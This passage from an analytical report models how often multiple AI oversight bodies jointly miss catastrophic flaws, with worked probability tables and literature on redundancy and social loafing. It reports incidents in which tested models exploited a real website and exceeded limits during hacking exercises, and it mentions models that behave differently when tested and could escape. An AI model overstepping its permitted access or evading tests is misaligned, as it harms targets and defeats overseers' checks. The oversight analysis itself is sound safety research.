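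The case provides little evidence about whether the reviewers missed anything. They worked as one team, so there was no second review to compare with theirs, and nobody has a full list of what the material contained. Their warnings about the agents are a reason to expect errors, but may also mean they checked the output with some care.

OpenAI (2026) explained in August that Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers, had given OpenAI's models an exercise in which they had to break into a fictional target. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain, and a model exploited the real website. Irregular told OpenAI that the same testing environment had led to related incidents involving other developers. ITPro has linked Irregular's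 misconfigurations to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

One contractor's mistake thus affected the testing of several companies' models. This is dependence between systems, whereas P_n concerns several bodies that examine the same system. The earlier estimate that 100 systems have about a 3.9% chance of at least one missed flaw assumed that misses in different systems are independent. If a contractor's faulty test hid flaws in several developers' models, the average number of missed flaws could stay the same, but the misses would cluster.

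Irregular failed to contain the models, and there is no sign that this mistake hid a dangerous ability. To estimate β from such a case, researchers would need to find a flaw that several bodies missed because they relied on Irregular's results.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in the same month for a different reason. It deliberately gave models internet access during a hacking exercise but did not tell them exactly what they could do with it. Models went beyond the limits in 19 events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. OpenAI sees both incidents as part of the broader problem of making test environments keep pace with more capable models. But Irregular's fix, disconnecting the models, would not have clarified the institute's instructions. So two bodies can fail in similar ways without sharing a cause that a single repair would remove.

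### The running example with an access cause

To see how a partial common cause changes the joint miss probability, suppose that each body still misses 20% of catastrophic flaws and that two independent causes account for some of those misses. A universal cause, such as a danger that nobody thinks to look for, makes all four bodies miss the flaw in 2% of cases, the same *c* as in the earlier calculation with a β of 0.1. An access cause, with probability *a*, makes the evaluator, the institute and the regulator miss it in 8% of cases but never affects the developer. The 2% and the 8% are illustrative.

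The developer's independent miss probability, s_D, is 18.4%, as before.

An outside body catches a flaw only if both causes spare it and its own work succeeds. Its catch rate is 80%, so

80% = 98% × 92% × (1 − s_O)

Dividing 80% by 90.16% gives 1 − s_O = 88.7%, so s_O is 11.3%. The outside bodies now make fewer independent errors than the developer only because the example fixes everyone's total error rate at 20% and shared causes account for more of the outside bodies' errors.

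Out of 10,000 systems with one catastrophic flaw each:

- The universal cause hides 200 flaws from everyone. The developer misses 18.4% of the other 9,800, or 1,800. Its total is 2,000, or **20%**.
- The access cause hides 8% of those 1,800, or 144, from every outside body. The evaluator misses 11.3% of the remaining 1,656, or about 187. Together with the 200 and the 144, that leaves 531, or **5.31%**.
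- The institute misses 11.3% of the 187, or about 21. The total is 365, or **3.65%**.
- The regulator misses 11.3% of the 21, or about 2. The total is 346, or **3.46%**.

In general, with the developer and n − 1 outside bodies,

**P_n = c + (1 − c) × s_D × [a + (1 − a) × s_Oⁿ⁻¹]**

Adding the evaluator reduces the joint miss probability to 5.31%, the same as with a β of 0.1 and no access cause, because the evaluator and the developer share only the universal cause. The access cause changes the results once the third and fourth bodies are added. The joint miss probability for all four bodies was 2.11% without the access cause. With it, adding the regulator lowers the probability by only 0.19 percentage points, and the four bodies do as well as 2.1 independent ones.

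The next table shows what the beta-factor formula would give for all four bodies if researchers estimated a single β from pairs of them. The correct answer is 3.46%.

| Pairs used for the estimate | Both miss | β | Predicted P_4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and one outside body | 5.3% | 0.10 | 2.1% |
| Two outside bodies | 11.0% | 0.49 | 9.9% |
| Average of all six pairs | 8.1% | 0.30 | 6.1% |

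A prediction based on every pair would be nearly twice the true figure, even with perfect data. A symmetric model with partial causes comes closer. If the 8% is spread evenly over the four possible groups of three, so that each group has a 2% chance of being affected, P_4 is 3.2%. But all four bodies are interchangeable in that model, so it can't show which one to change.

### A regulator with its own source of information

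Now suppose the regulator gets its information without the developer's permission, so the access cause no longer affects it. If it still misses 20% of flaws overall, its independent miss probability rises from 11.3% to 18.4%, the same as the developer's.

The first three bodies still miss 365 flaws. The universal cause hides 200 of them, the access cause hid 144 from the evaluator and the institute, and all three bodies missed the other 21 independently. A regulator that depends on the developer's permission can find only those 21, and catches about 19. A regulator with its own information can find any of the 165 that the universal cause doesn't hide. It misses 18.4% of them, or about 30, and catches 135, which lowers the joint miss probability to 230 in 10,000, or **2.30%**.

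The regulator now catches seven times as many of the flaws that reach it, although it is no more accurate than before. Which shared causes affect a body can therefore matter more than the number of bodies. The developer, the evaluator and a regulator with its own information would together miss 2.61% of flaws, while all four bodies would miss 3.46% if the access cause affected every outsider. An unlimited number of outside bodies that all needed the developer's permission would still miss 3.44%.

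A regulator that escapes the access cause could miss far more flaws than one that relies on the developer and still produce a lower four-body figure. If it missed half of all flaws, the figure would be 2.81%, compared with 3.46% for a regulator that relies on the developer but misses only 20%. It would have to miss 89% before the two figures were equal. This matters for the European Commission's AI Office, which has strong legal powers but little practice so far.

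The benefit depends on how often the access cause occurs, which nobody has measured. In the table, q stays at 20% for every body and the universal cause stays at 2%.

| Access cause (a) | P_4, regulator needs permission | P_4, regulator has its own information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.11% | 2.11% |
| 2% | 2.44% | 2.16% |
| 8% | 3.46% | 2.30% |
| 15% | 4.70% | 2.50% |

If restrictions rarely hide a flaw, changing the regulator's access achieves little.

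Legal powers may also overcome the access cause only partly. A regulator that demands documents still receives them from the developer, and it has to know what to ask for. If its powers overcame the access cause half the time, with q still at 20%, the joint miss probability would be 2.86%, about midway between the two results. A regulator that ran its own tests on the model, or heard directly from employees, would depend less on the developer's choice of documents. It would still miss the 2% of flaws that the universal cause hides from everyone, including the developer's engineers.

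## Hard-to-find flaws that several bodies miss without a shared cause

Two oversight bodies can miss the same flaw even when nothing links them, such as a shared tool or a withheld record, because some flaws are harder for anyone to find. AI audits already show considerable *difficulty variation* of this kind. The AI investigator that Sheshadri and colleagues built missed one hidden behaviour in 6% of runs and another in 73%. If those were the only two behaviours and equally common, a single run would miss 40% of the time. Two separate runs would both miss 27% of the time, rather than the 16% that the product rule predicts. Such a contrasting pair exaggerates the spread, but any variation in difficulty makes joint misses more common than the product rule predicts.

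Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically that having separate teams write programs to the same specification does not make the programs' failures independent. Knight and Leveson published their experiment with student programmers a year later.

### From difficulty to joint misses

Each flaw has its own miss probability, θ (theta), the share of competent bodies that would miss it. Eckhardt and Lee define θ for software as the share of programmers, in a large and partly imaginary population, whose programs would fail on a given input. The overall miss probability q is the average of θ over all flaws.

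Assume that the bodies work separately, so that for any particular flaw their misses are independent. All *n* bodies miss a flaw of difficulty θ with probability θⁿ. Averaging over the flaws gives

**P_n = average of θⁿ**

The product rule does these steps in the opposite order. It averages θ first, which gives q, and then raises q to the power *n*. For two bodies, the difference between the results is the variance of θ, meaning its average squared distance from q:

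Var(θ) = average of (θ − q)²

= average of θ² − 2q × (average of θ) + q²

The average of θ² is P_2 and the average of θ is q, so this simplifies to P_2 − q², and

**P_2 = q² + Var(θ)**

A variance is never negative, so variation in difficulty can only raise P_2 above the value given by the product rule. Eckhardt and Lee proved that misses are independent only if θ is the same for practically every flaw, which they thought unlikely in most applications. They illustrate the effect with two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

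Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result by what an observer learns from a miss. If we already know which flaw is at issue, learning that the developer missed it doesn't change our estimate of the evaluator's chances. Usually we don't know, so the developer's miss is evidence that the flaw is hard to find, and the evaluator is then more likely to miss it too. This holds even when the two bodies work completely separately.

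### Easy and hard flaws

Suppose 80% of catastrophic flaws are easy to find, and each body misses them 5% of the time. The other 20% are hard to find, and each body misses them 80% of the time. The average miss rate is 80% × 5% + 20% × 80% = 20%, the same q as in the running example. The table covers 10,000 flaws, 8,000 easy and 2,000 hard.

| Bodies | Easy flaws all miss | Hard flaws all miss | P_n | Hard share of the missed flaws |
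|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,600 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 20 | 1,280 | 13% | 98% |
| 3 | 1 | 1,024 | 10.3% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 819 | 8.2% | almost 100% |

The evaluator misses 20% of all flaws but 65% of those the developer missed, because four-fifths of that group are hard to find. Nearly all the flaws that both miss are hard to find, so each further body catches only about a fifth of those left.

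The joint miss probability falls slowly, but it keeps falling toward zero. Ten bodies would all miss 2.1% of flaws, and 14 would all miss less than 1%. The beta-factor model, fitted to the same 13% for two bodies, gives a β of 0.62 and a minimum of 12.3%, which four bodies practically reach. A fifth body adds almost nothing in that model, but here it would cut the joint miss probability from 8.2% to 6.6%.

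Variation in how hard flaws are to find also affects which improvements are worth making. If every body halved its miss rate on easy flaws, q would fall from 20% to 18% and P_4 would stay at 8.2%. If every body instead cut its miss rate on hard flaws from 80% to 70%, q would again fall to 18%, but P_4 would drop to 4.8%. A body that reports only its overall catch rate would look equally improved in both cases.

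Eckhardt and Lee mainly studied systems in which several programs decide by majority vote. In one of their illustrations, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17.

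Adding bodies can even do harm if a developer acts on a flaw only when most of them report it. In the example, three bodies leave 18.5% of the flaws unaddressed and five leave 18.9%. As more bodies are added, the figure rises towards 20%, the same as for a single body. This happens because most bodies miss each hard flaw, so a larger panel is more likely to have a majority that misses it. When one report is enough for the developer to act, an extra body that works separately can never raise the joint miss probability.

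### What a result for two bodies leaves open

Suppose researchers know that each body misses 20% of flaws and that two bodies together miss 5.31%. The beta-factor model produces those figures with a β of 0.1, and it then gives 2.11% for four bodies. But variation in how hard flaws are to find can also produce the 20% and 5.31%.

Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed the *beta-binomial* model for programs that fail together. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the beta factor. It assumes that θ varies smoothly between 0 and 1 along a curve called a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. If *k* bodies have already missed a flaw, the chance that the next one misses it too is

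(a + k) / (a + b + k)

With no earlier misses, this is a / (a + b), which must equal 20%. After one miss, it must equal 5.31 / 20, or 26.5%. Both conditions hold when a = 2.25 and b = 9, and these values give the figures for the third and fourth bodies.

| Body | Misses if all earlier ones did: beta-factor | Misses if all earlier ones did: beta-binomial | P_n, beta-factor | P_n, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
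| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 26.5% | 5.31% | 5.31% |
| 3 | 49% | 32% | 2.61% | 1.70% |
| 4 | 81% | 37% | 2.11% | 0.63% |

The beta-factor and beta-binomial models give the same estimate for two bodies, but their estimates for four differ by a factor of more than three. With ten bodies, the beta-factor model still gives 2.0%, while the beta-binomial model gives 0.01%.

Mathematically, the beta-factor model is an extreme case of difficulty variation, in which 2% of flaws have a θ of 100% and the rest have a θ of 18.4%. It gives a P_4 of 2.11%, the highest of any pattern of difficulty with the same one-body and two-body figures. P_4 is lowest, at 0.37%, when a quarter of flaws are so obvious that nobody misses them and the rest are equally hard, so that each body after the first misses 26.5% of the flaws that reach it. The data on pairs therefore only narrow P_4 to between these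 two values, and only if the bodies are equally good and miss any particular flaw independently. Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that the single correlation coefficient in an earlier software model could capture how failures coincide.

A British experiment on railway signalling software can be used to compare the models. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) describes how computer science students searched two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults that had come up in real projects. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested how the program behaved. The published miss rate for each fault lets us calculate how often four separate students would all miss one. The table compares that figure with predictions from one-person and two-person results.

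| Chance that all four miss a fault | Four code checkers | Four testers |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| Beta-binomial model | 11.6% | 16.8% |
| Calculated from each fault's miss rate | 11.4% | 17.7% |
| Beta-factor model | 16.8% | 22.4% |

The beta-binomial model comes close to the observed joint misses for both groups, while the beta-factor model overstates them by a quarter to a half. However, the experimenters chose faults that either method could in principle detect. Some were very hard to find (94% of testers missed one of them), but the experiment included none of the invisible faults that the beta-factor model is designed to represent.

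Variation in difficulty also explains the failures of programs written by AI coding agents better than a floor does. On the inputs behind most of the joint failures that Ron and colleagues recorded, 18 of the 48 programs failed, so θ is about 38%. Each additional program should therefore cut joint failures to a little over a third of their previous level, and the third and fourth programs did roughly that.

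The evidence on human auditors of AI research doesn't favour either model. With the β of about 0.6 estimated from Shenoy and colleagues' sabotage experiment, even 20 auditors would all miss roughly 45% of the planted problems. A beta-binomial model fitted to the same result predicts that ten auditors would all miss about 37% and 20 would all miss about 29%. Nobody has assigned that many people to one record, so both predictions are untested.

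### Choosing between the models

The beta-factor model is the better guess if some flaws leave no trace in anything the four bodies examine, or belong to a category that none of them tests for. An AI system that recognises when it is being tested might have such a flaw.

If a competent body has some chance of finding each flaw, the beta-binomial is more realistic. For instance, a team that stops after four hours might miss a jailbreak that takes an expert six hours to find, but another team could find it sooner by getting lucky or trying a better idea early.

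AI systems could well have both kinds of flaw. If 1% of flaws are invisible to everyone and the rest vary smoothly in difficulty, with q and the two-body figure unchanged, P_4 is 1.3%, about midway between the two models. Someone who must show that four bodies are safe enough should use the beta-factor result, since it is the worst case the pair data allow.

Researchers could test the two models by planting flaws and having all four bodies look for them. Out of 500 flaws, all four would miss about 11 on average under the beta-factor model and about 3 under the beta-binomial model. But researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of, so the test would tend to leave out any category that nobody has considered. A result close to 3 would not rule out a floor from such flaws.

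### Bodies that find different flaws hard

So far, a hard flaw has been hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption for programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own θ for each input. For two oversight bodies A and B, the joint miss probability becomes

**P_2 = q_A × q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)**

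The last term, the covariance, is positive if the flaws that are hard for A to find tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If every flaw is as hard for A as it is for B, the covariance equals the variance of θ, and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's.

In the earlier example, an evaluator and an institute each miss 5% of flaws in their own field and 35% in the other's. The covariance between their misses is −2.25 percentage points, so they both miss 1.75% of flaws instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

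The same two specialisms can be divided among four bodies in several ways, all with a q of 20%:

| Specialisms of the four bodies | P_4 |
|---|---|
| All four the same | 0.75% |
| Three and one | 0.11% |
| Two and two | 0.03% |

Both mixed arrangements have a lower chance of a miss than the 0.16% given by the product rule. Littlewood and Miller proved a general version of this result for systems in which one success is enough. If the available methods are otherwise equally good, it is best to use all of them and divide the work as evenly as possible.

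In the railway experiment, Littlewood and colleagues found some of this complementarity, though no one had planned it. Code checkers missed 70% of the faults in code that handled train subroutes, while testers missed 29%. Checkers missed 33% of the other faults, and testers missed 55%. Two checkers would both miss 24.4% of all faults, and two testers would both miss 30.6%. A checker and a tester would both miss 18.9%, slightly below the 20.6% that the product rule gives. The published miss rates imply that a group of two checkers and two testers would miss 4.7% of faults, compared with 11.4% for four checkers and 17.7% for four testers.

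That is encouraging for oversight bodies that use different methods, but a planner can't assume the covariance will be negative. In one of the two signalling programs it was slightly positive. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini write that there currently seems to be no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system before measuring it. They expect it to be positive in practice, because what is difficult for one team is usually at least somewhat difficult for another. Even with a positive covariance, two equally good bodies will miss less together if their weaknesses differ somewhat than if their weaknesses are identical. So Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, treats Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case.

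Different weaknesses also can't always make up for one body being much worse at finding flaws. Only a quarter of the planted railway faults involved train subroutes. If half of them had, two testers would together have missed 19.2% of faults, slightly less than the 19.4% for a checker and a tester. The covariance would still have been negative, but checkers would have been so much worse than testers on that mix that replacing a tester with a checker would have raised the miss rate more than the added variety lowered it.

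To estimate the covariance for AI oversight, researchers would need each body's miss rate on many individual flaws. Real catastrophic flaws are too rare for that, but researchers might be able to measure miss rates for broad classes, such as hidden objectives or weak safeguards against biological misuse. In the railway data, using two classes of fault instead of 16 separate faults gave almost the right answer for a checker paired with a tester, 18.8% instead of 18.9%. For two checkers it gave 20.7% instead of 24.4%, because class averages leave out differences in difficulty between faults in the same class. Estimates from broad classes are therefore likely to make similar bodies look more independent than they are.

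### Not knowing how good the bodies are

The same averaging applies when q is uncertain. Suppose every flaw is equally hard to find and the four bodies miss flaws independently, all with the same probability q, which is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. The best single estimate of q is still 20%. All four bodies miss a flaw 0.0006% of the time if q is 5%, and 1.5% of the time if it is 35%. The average is 0.75%, nearly five times the 0.16% that the product rule gives when q is set to 20%.

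That 0.75% equals the figure for four bodies with the same specialism, because both calculations raise 5% and 35% to the fourth power and average the results. The two cases differ in what further testing could change. A test with a few dozen planted flaws would probably show whether q is 5% or 35%, but some flaws would still be harder to find than others, even after researchers had measured the difference perfectly.

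One body's miss is now evidence that the others will miss the flaw too. After the developer misses a flaw, the chance that q is 35% rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the evaluator's expected miss probability rises from 20% to 31%. Littlewood describes a similar effect in hardware, where a component that has failed in one environment is probably weak and so more likely to fail in the next.

These results depend on all four bodies sharing the same uncertain q. If each body's q is independently either 5% or 35%, P_4 returns to 0.16%. Risk analysts disagree about whether to treat uncertainty about machine failure rates as shared or independent. Wilson and Hunt (2000) argued that treating components as correlated when their failure rates come from the same data gives overly conservative answers.

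For AI oversight, assuming a common uncertainty seems closer to the truth, because the little evidence about any body's q comes from the same few experiments with planted flaws. If real flaws are harder to find than planted ones, those experiments understate q for the developer, evaluator, institute and regulator alike. But the bodies' skills also differ for separate reasons, so a reasonable figure lies between 0.16% and 0.75%.

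Uncertainty about q matters much less when the bodies share a common cause of failure. At a β of 0.1, giving q even odds of being 5% or 35% raises P_4 only from 2.11% to 2.5%, because the floor still averages 2%.

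## Adding a fifth body compared with making the four less alike

If four bodies each miss 20% of catastrophic flaws and β is 0.1, all four miss the same flaw 2.11% of the time. Adding another body, improving the existing ones or making them less alike could lower that figure. The table compares five such changes under three sets of assumptions. "Twice as good" means that a body misses half as many flaws.

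| Change | q = 20%, β = 0.1 | q = 20%, β = 0 | q = 50%, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11% | 0.16% | 9.8% |
| One body twice as good, common cause unchanged | 2.05% | 0.08% | 7.1% |
| Fifth body of the same kind | 2.02% | 0.032% | 7.3% |
| β halved | 1.13% | 0.16% | 8.0% |
| All four bodies twice as good, same β | 1.01% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| Fifth body that escapes the common cause | 0.42% | 0.032% | 4.9% |

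In the running example, the four bodies all miss 211 flaws out of 10,000. The common cause hides 200 of these, and the bodies miss the other 11 independently. Each change works on a different part of the 211:

- **One better body.** The improved body misses 10% of flaws, including the 2% that the common cause hides. Its independent miss probability is therefore (10% − 2%) / 98% = 8.2% instead of 18.4%. The 11 flaws fall to 5, which leaves 205.
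- **An ordinary fifth body.** It misses 18.4% of the 11 flaws, or 2, and all of the 200. That leaves 202.
- **Half the β.** The common cause now hides 100 flaws. With q still at 20%, the independent miss probability rises slightly to 19% / 99% = 19.2%, so the four bodies independently miss 13 flaws instead of 11. The total is 113.
- **Four better bodies.** With q at 10% and β at 0.1, the common cause again hides 100 flaws. The bodies independently miss fewer than one more, for a total of 101.
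- **A fifth body that escapes the common cause.** It can find any of the 211 flaws and misses 20% of them, which leaves 42.

A better body or an ordinary fifth one can only reduce the 11 misses per 10,000 that come from independent failures. The larger gains come from reducing the 200 that come from the common cause. The result for four better bodies holds only if the common cause also becomes rarer. If it doesn't, the chance of a miss is 2.01%. The result for a halved β depends less on the choice of model, since the C-factor variant gives 1.11% instead of 1.13%.

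A fifth body that escapes the common cause could miss 95% of flaws and still lower the joint miss probability more than an ordinary fifth body that misses 20%. But a fifth body is unlikely to escape completely if the common cause is a danger that nobody thinks to look for. A fifth body that found a quarter of the 200 hidden flaws would lower the joint miss probability to 1.52%, a reduction more than six times as large as an ordinary fifth body would achieve.

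The other columns show when the ranking changes. If misses are independent, an ordinary fifth body cuts the joint miss probability fivefold, from 0.16% to 0.032%, while halving β does nothing because it is already zero. An ordinary fifth body also does better than halving β when each body misses half of all flaws, because all four then miss almost as many flaws independently as through the common cause. At a β of 0.1, the two changes work about equally well when q is 45%. Auditors in the experiments with planted flaws often missed a larger share, so the case for adding a body may be stronger than the running example suggests.

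### How an added body can do harm

These results assume that adding a body doesn't change how the others behave. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disputed that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after US officials responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by adding guards at nuclear facilities. He warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure, and he named three ways in which duplication, which Landau had seen as a source of safety, could backfire.

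Sagan calls one of them common-mode error. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains it with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that every engine stops, but more likely that one catches fire and brings down the aircraft. An extra guard could likewise be an insider who helps the attackers. Each AI oversight body with access to an unreleased model is another place from which the model could escape or attackers could steal it. Irregular's misconfigured exercise, in which an OpenAI model exploited a real website, was a failure of this type. P_n leaves out such harm because it counts only misses.

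Shirking happens when people do less because they expect others to do the job. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but a shared blind spot would explain the failure equally well.

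Overcompensation means taking more risks because the system seems safer. A developer might release a more dangerous model because five bodies will examine it instead of four. This would raise the share of systems with a catastrophic flaw rather than the chance of missing one. An ordinary fifth body lowers the joint miss probability by about 4%, so a rise in the share of flawed systems from 2% to 2.09% would cancel the gain. If the fifth body escapes the common cause, the share would have to reach 10% to cancel the gain. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* raises the related concern that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

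Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms. Common-mode error made the simulated security system backfire, and shirking made that worse. Overcompensation left the system more vulnerable to common-mode error but did not cause a backfire by itself. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how strong the effects are, because Ghaffarzadegan had to choose their strength.

Bunn (2004) makes the same criticism of Sagan's numbers in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Sagan's model of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective. Each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn instead multiplies each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 whenever another joins. The table gives the chance that every guard fails, assuming that their failures are independent apart from the effect of shirking.

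| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Times 0.85 each time | Times 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 16% | 13% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 17% | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 24% | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 44% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 100% | 8.8% | 0.5% |

The best number of guards is two, five or more than six, depending on the assumption. Bunn finds the multiplication assumption more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, so their managers evidently don't think effectiveness collapses after a handful of guards. But he had no data on the real size of the effect.

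Bunn adds that hiring many guards quickly can mean weaker background checks, lower standards and less training, a danger Sagan doesn't mention. Interviews with guards suggested that this had begun to happen at some US plants after 2001. A fifth AI oversight body would have to recruit from a small pool of specialists, some of whom now work for the other four.

### Why a body might do less

In Ting's model, a political principal, such as a legislature, decides how many agencies will handle a task, and the agencies' aims may differ from the principal's. Several agencies can achieve less than one if each leaves the work to the others. Redundancy helps most when none of the agencies shares the principal's aims, and less when even one agency's aims are fairly close to the principal's. For AI oversight, this suggests that a government gains more from an extra body if it distrusts all the existing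 ones than if one of them already shares its aims.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, analyzes the incentives of monitors who are penalized only if all of them miss an error. One monitor's care then matters only when every other monitor misses the error. If each of n monitors independently misses it with probability q, this happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. When q is 20%, that is 0.8% with four bodies and 0.16% with five. A fifth body therefore cuts each body's incentive to be careful by a factor of five, and Cheng proves that every monitor's miss probability rises as a result.

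The joint miss probability may also rise, depending on how much effort care takes. Adding monitors lowers it only if a monitor can save a lot of effort by being slightly less careful. In the borderline case, each halving of a monitor's miss probability takes the same amount of effort, and adding a second monitor leaves the joint probability unchanged. If one monitor working alone would choose to miss 20% of errors, two would each choose to miss 44.7%, and together they would still miss 44.7% × 44.7% = 20%.

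Real oversight bodies have other reasons to be careful. An evaluator that overlooks a flaw may lose its reputation even if a regulator catches the flaw later. If each body is held responsible for its own misses, the number of other bodies has much less effect on how careful it is.

### Experiments on shared monitoring

Psychologists call this kind of slackening social loafing, and Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured it in people who monitor machines in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's 144 diagnoses against raw data such as temperature and pressure. Some believed that they alone were responsible for the checks. The others believed that they shared the task with a partner at the next workstation and that only the team's result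 would count.

Participants who worked alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while those who shared the task each checked 85. Together, the two members of a pair checked 125 different diagnoses, but the difference between pairs and solo participants was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

If an unchecked diagnosis counts as a miss, solo participants had a miss rate of 22%, close to the running example's 20%. Two such people working independently would both have skipped about 5% of diagnoses, but the actual pairs skipped 13%. Loafing therefore removed about half of the expected gain. A non-significant result from 36 people is weak evidence for Cymek and her co-authors' conclusion that loafing can eliminate the gain entirely. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured effort rather than missed faults.

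A later study from the same line of research, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. Participants who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer of them than participants who worked alone, and the teams did no better than one person. Participants who shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person. This fits Cheng's model, in which the problem arises when people answer only for the joint result.

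Oversight bodies usually work one after another rather than at the same time, and the evidence on that arrangement is more encouraging. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists read mammograms. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one partner inspecting after the other. Second inspectors searched for significantly less time when they could see what the first had marked, but neither partner loafed when the marks were hidden. In both experiments, the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

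The order of work also matters if the earlier checker has a strong reputation. Cymek cites a study in which people checking documents spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had checked them first, but not when the colleague was less reliable. A regulator that receives a clean report from a respected evaluator could likewise check less carefully and miss more.

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) similarly found that pairs of people who checked independently for misrouted trains were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The experiment had 198 participants.

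There is less evidence from real workplaces. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of hospital studies, found too little evidence to say whether a second check reduces errors. Most of the studies didn't establish whether the second check was independent, so their results can't show whether a second checker was useless or merely followed the first.

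### Break-even points

These experiments raise the question of how much slackening it takes to cancel the benefit of an added body. The break-even point is the q at which the larger group misses as many flaws together as the smaller group did at a q of 20%. For a fifth body and independent misses, it is the solution to

q⁵ = 0.2⁴

which is 27.6%. The next table gives the break-even points for each added body, with q at 20% beforehand. In the last column, slackening raises only the independent misses, and the common cause keeps hiding 2% of flaws.

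| Body added | β = 0 | β stays at 0.1 | Common cause stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 44.7% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| Third | 34.2% | 30.7% | 33.7% |
| Fourth | 29.9% | 23.8% | 29.5% |
| Fifth | 27.6% | 20.9% | 27.3% |

At a constant β of 0.1, the fifth body's gain disappears if every body's miss probability rises from 20% to 20.9%, a change too small to notice. The fourth body's gain disappears at 23.8%. Both figures are low because, with β constant, shared misses rise with each body's miss probability. At 20.9%, the common cause makes all the bodies miss 2.09% of flaws instead of 2%, and those extra nine flaws in 10,000 cancel nearly all of the fifth body's gain.

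If each body becomes a little sloppier in its own way, the fifth body remains worthwhile until q reaches 27.3%. The low break-even point applies if they all start to neglect the same things, for example because each drops an expensive test that it assumes another body will run. The main concern when adding a fifth body is therefore tests that every body might leave to another.

A loss as large as the one in the Berlin experiments would exceed most of these limits. If a body that normally catches 80% of flaws found 25% fewer, it would catch 60%, and its q of 40% would be above every break-even point in the table except those for the second body. However, that loss occurred when a second person was added to the task. Nobody has shown that adding a fourth or fifth would cause another drop of the same size, and oversight bodies with separate mandates probably feel less able to rely on each other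 than two students sharing a screen task.

### When an added check makes others look harder

Adding a body can also make the existing ones try harder. Bunn reports that guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. They might have been willing to stay and fight if there had been more of them. With more guards, a plant can also require two people for critical tasks, which limits what one insider can do.

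A developer that expects outsiders to examine its model has a reason to look for embarrassing flaws before they do. If adding a fifth body lowers every body's q from 20% to 19% at a β of 0.1, the joint miss probability falls to 1.92%. That reduction is more than twice what the fifth body brings when nobody changes their effort. In this calculation, a small increase in care matters as much as a small decrease.

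How the developer uses the extra effort matters more than the amount. If it halves its own miss probability but still overlooks every flaw the common cause hides, the five bodies together miss 2.01% of flaws, barely better than before. If it instead widens its search and finds half of those hidden flaws, the figure falls to 1.02%.

*Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) gives a reason to doubt that a developer would widen its search. In its model, an agency drafts regulations, and an overseer can veto them but can observe only some of the agency's effort. Oversight can improve the regulations, but it also leads the agency to put too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into the rest.

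An AI developer's visible work would be documented tests for familiar dangers, while its invisible work would include open-ended searches that usually find nothing. Extra scrutiny could then make the developer better at finding flaws that others would also find, but worse at finding those nobody else looks for. The comparison best fits the European Commission, the only one of these outside bodies with anything like a veto.

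Cymek describes how airport X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons among real bags, because screeners who rarely see a weapon tend to miss the few that appear. Planting flaws for oversight bodies to find could likewise keep up their effort on rare dangers, and also measure their q. Bunn similarly proposed using mock attacks on nuclear plants to find out how the size of a guard force affects its performance.

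### Reforms that could lower β

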